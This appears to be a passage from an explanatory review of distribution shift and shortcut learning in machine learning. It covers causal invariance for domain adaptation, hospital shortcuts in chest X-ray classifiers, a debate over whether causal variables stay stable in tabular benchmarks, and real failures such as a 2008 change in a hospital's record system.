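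The evidence that hidden confounding is common in real data is also limited. Reddy and colleagues measured shifts between settings in eight datasets and found changes in the inputs, the labels and the relation between them. They measured the change in that relation with mutual information, which can't exceed one bit for a yes-or-no label. Seven of their eight estimates are around 2, so the estimates of its size are unreliable. A change in the relation also needn't come from an unobserved variable that affects both inputs and label. For example, a state might change the income limit for food stamps.

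### When a few labelled examples are available

A developer who can label a few examples from the new setting doesn't have to decide in advance which features are stable. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much causal knowledge adds in this case, for linear regression with plenty of data from the old setting and little from the new one.

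One example is predicting skin cancer from its causes and symptoms in a population with a different skin tone. The developer knows that one symptom's relation to the disease has changed, but doesn't know whether a second symptom's relation has changed too. The developer could use the causes alone or add the second symptom. Leaving it out wastes information if its relation to the disease is stable, but including it could do harm if that relation has changed.

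The developer can fit both models on the old data and use the new examples to choose between them. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two models' expected squared errors in the new setting. With $M$ candidate models and $n$ labelled examples from that setting, Kostin and colleagues prove that the choice is reliable if $\Delta$ is larger than roughly

$$\frac{\log M}{n}$$

provided there is enough old data and the inputs have not shifted too far. They also prove that no algorithm can reliably exploit a difference much smaller than this. Simple cross-validation may need a difference of order $1/\sqrt n$. With 100 new examples, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

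When the differences are large enough, the number of new examples needed can fall considerably. Learning a model with $d$ inputs from the new data alone takes on the order of $d/\epsilon$ examples to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible error, while choosing among models that already include a very good one takes only on the order of $d$. With 20 inputs and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, that is on the order of 20 examples instead of 2,000.

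In linear causal models, the candidate predictors differ greatly under large shifts, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new setting is very different. Kostin and colleagues suggest that standard training still often performs best on realistic benchmarks because the available data may not be enough to identify the invariant features, and because those features may predict poorly in the particular test setting.

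### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

Collecting data from more places can also create a shortcut. In *When More is Less*, Compton and colleagues used four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital source and with between 100,000 and 243,000 images. They trained networks to recognise nine labels, including pneumonia and edema, first on images from one hospital and then on images from two. They always tested on both hospitals and defined worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy across four groups, which were the patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

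Adding training data from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and labels (43%), even though the test set included patients from that hospital. The share rose to 51% when the total number of training images was kept fixed. Earlier work by John Zech and others found that combining two hospitals improved average accuracy, so part of the disagreement may come from measuring average rather than worst-group accuracy.

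The likely cause is that disease rates differ between hospitals. Edema appears in 26% of the images in the CheXpert collection but in only 1.2% of those in the PadChest collection. In a training set that combines the two, about 98% of the images with edema come from CheXpert, so any sign of which hospital an image came from helps to predict the disease. Networks can find such signs easily. One network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from a central patch of only 8 by 8 pixels.

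A network that uses this shortcut should improve on sick patients from the hospital with more disease and healthy patients from the one with less, and get worse on everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases where adding data from the second hospital did harm. But adding data from a hospital with little disease also lowers the overall disease rate, which can make a network less likely to predict disease in any patient. Some of the errors on sick patients may therefore come from the lower disease rate rather than from recognising the hospital.

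Additional data almost always improved predictions of an enlarged heart but often worsened predictions of pneumonia. Pneumonia was harder to recognise, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16% compared with 36% for an enlarged heart, so the hospital cue may have been more useful to the network when predicting pneumonia.

Compton and colleagues balanced each pair of hospitals by removing images, mostly of patients without the disease, from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, balancing improved on the unbalanced combination 45 times, but the balanced pair also beat training on the original hospital alone in only 33 of those 45. In the other 61 cases, where adding the second hospital's data had already helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times.

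Some of these failures occurred because balancing discarded data. When Compton and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, the share of combinations with lower worst-group accuracy fell from 27% to 16%. Balancing helped most for pairs of hospitals with very different disease rates, where the shortcut had been strongest. Balancing mostly removed healthy patients, so it also raised the overall disease rate, which could account for part of the improvement on sick patients.

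Balancing makes hospital and disease independent across the whole training set, but even when no data is lost, the two can still be related among images that look alike. Compton and colleagues suggest this may explain why balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The features of the atelectasis networks also contained the least information about the hospital, although a simple classifier could still identify the hospital from them 93% of the time.

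### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Standard training can look safe on a benchmark because the spurious features never become misleading enough for a classifier that ignores them to do better. In the animal photos, the background classifier beats the shape classifier wherever more than 85% of photos have the usual background. If every test region were above 85%, out-of-distribution accuracy would rise with in-distribution accuracy, and nobody would see a reason to remove the background.

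Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) make this objection to Nastl and Hardt's study in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They examined income, public health coverage and voting, three of the tasks where using all variables had the largest advantage. Many of the non-causal variables had almost the same relation to the label in both settings. The largest changes were often in variables that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that these variables were either wrongly classified or confounded by something unobserved.

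Another possibility is that a real causal effect differs from place to place. For example, Nastl and Hardt note that smaller school classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. Under either explanation, whether a variable is a cause is a poor predictor of whether its relation to the label is stable.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a shift that does make the smaller model better. The outcome is

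$$y=ax+s\,b^{\top}r+e$$

where $x$ is the causal variable, $r$ contains the variables they call non-causal, and $e$ is noise with a variance of 1. They trained models with $s=1$ and tested them with $s=1$ and $s=-1$. The model with all variables won when $s$ stayed the same, and the model with only $x$ won when it reversed.

A complete reversal isn't necessary. If $x$ and $r$ are independent, $r$ averages zero and $b^{\top}r$ has variance $V$, the expected squared errors with unlimited training data are

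$$\text{all variables: }\ 1+(1-s)^2V,\qquad x\text{ only: }\ 1+s^2V$$

so using only $x$ becomes better as soon as $s$ falls below 0.5. In this formula, though, $r$ helps to produce $y$ just as $x$ does. The simulation therefore demonstrates the danger of unstable variables, whether or not they are causes.

Nastl and Hardt anticipated part of this objection. They don't dispute the theory, and in one of their own simulations the causal variables predict better after a strong shift in only the variables that the label causes. They argue that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in tabular data, and that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where those methods work. They mention promising results on photos of wild animals.

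Benchmarks chosen because they contain a reversal would be better tests of debiasing methods, since a method's benefit can't be seen where standard training is already safe. But they would be useless for estimating how common reversals are. Nastl and Hardt's tasks are better suited to that, because most come from a general benchmark of distribution shifts that other researchers had assembled.

### Shortcuts that failed in a new setting

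Some real shifts have caused serious failures. Nastl and Hardt describe a study by Bret Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its record system, which altered how staff recorded measurements, and the models became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate when the researchers grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that different records of the same bodily measurement counted as one variable. The failure therefore came largely from how the data encoded patients' conditions.

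Another example comes from the satellite images that Xie and colleagues studied, where location made cropland predictions worse in new states. In ASSISTments, the variable that failed at new schools clearly affects the answer, so removing only non-causal variables would have kept it.

In the coloured digits, the correlation between colour and label reverses, but a new record system or an unfamiliar location can instead make a feature uninformative. Reversing how the model uses that feature, as Stable Feature Boosting does with colour, would then not improve its predictions.

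### How common the controlled shifts are in practice

No study here drew a random sample of real shifts, so none gives a reliable estimate of how often shortcuts fail. In Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, restricting a model to causal variables never clearly improved accuracy in the new setting. This suggests that changes as extreme as the reversal in the coloured digits are uncommon between the regions and populations that researchers have compared. Failures for particular groups seem much more common. The pattern expected from a hospital shortcut appeared in at least 37 of the 108 chest X-ray combinations, without any change in how the hospitals worked.

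Past data can't show what the next shift will be. Records from 2001 and 2002, for example, could not have shown which entries a new system would change in 2008. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a developer without data from the new setting has to assume that something stays the same.

Even with data from both settings, researchers may not be able to tell why a relationship changed. If fewer families with a given income receive food stamps in one state than in another, the reason could be stricter rules or an unrecorded difference between the families. Both explanations can fit the same data on income and food stamps, but they lead to different predictions for a third state.

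Using a model can also change the correlation it relies on. In the 1990s, Gregory Cooper and colleagues built a model to find pneumonia patients whose risk of death was low enough to treat them at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues later pointed out that patients with asthma had a lower death rate in such data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The correlation would have held in any hospital with the same policy, but it would have failed once doctors used the model to send those patients home. No test on existing hospital records would have exposed this danger.
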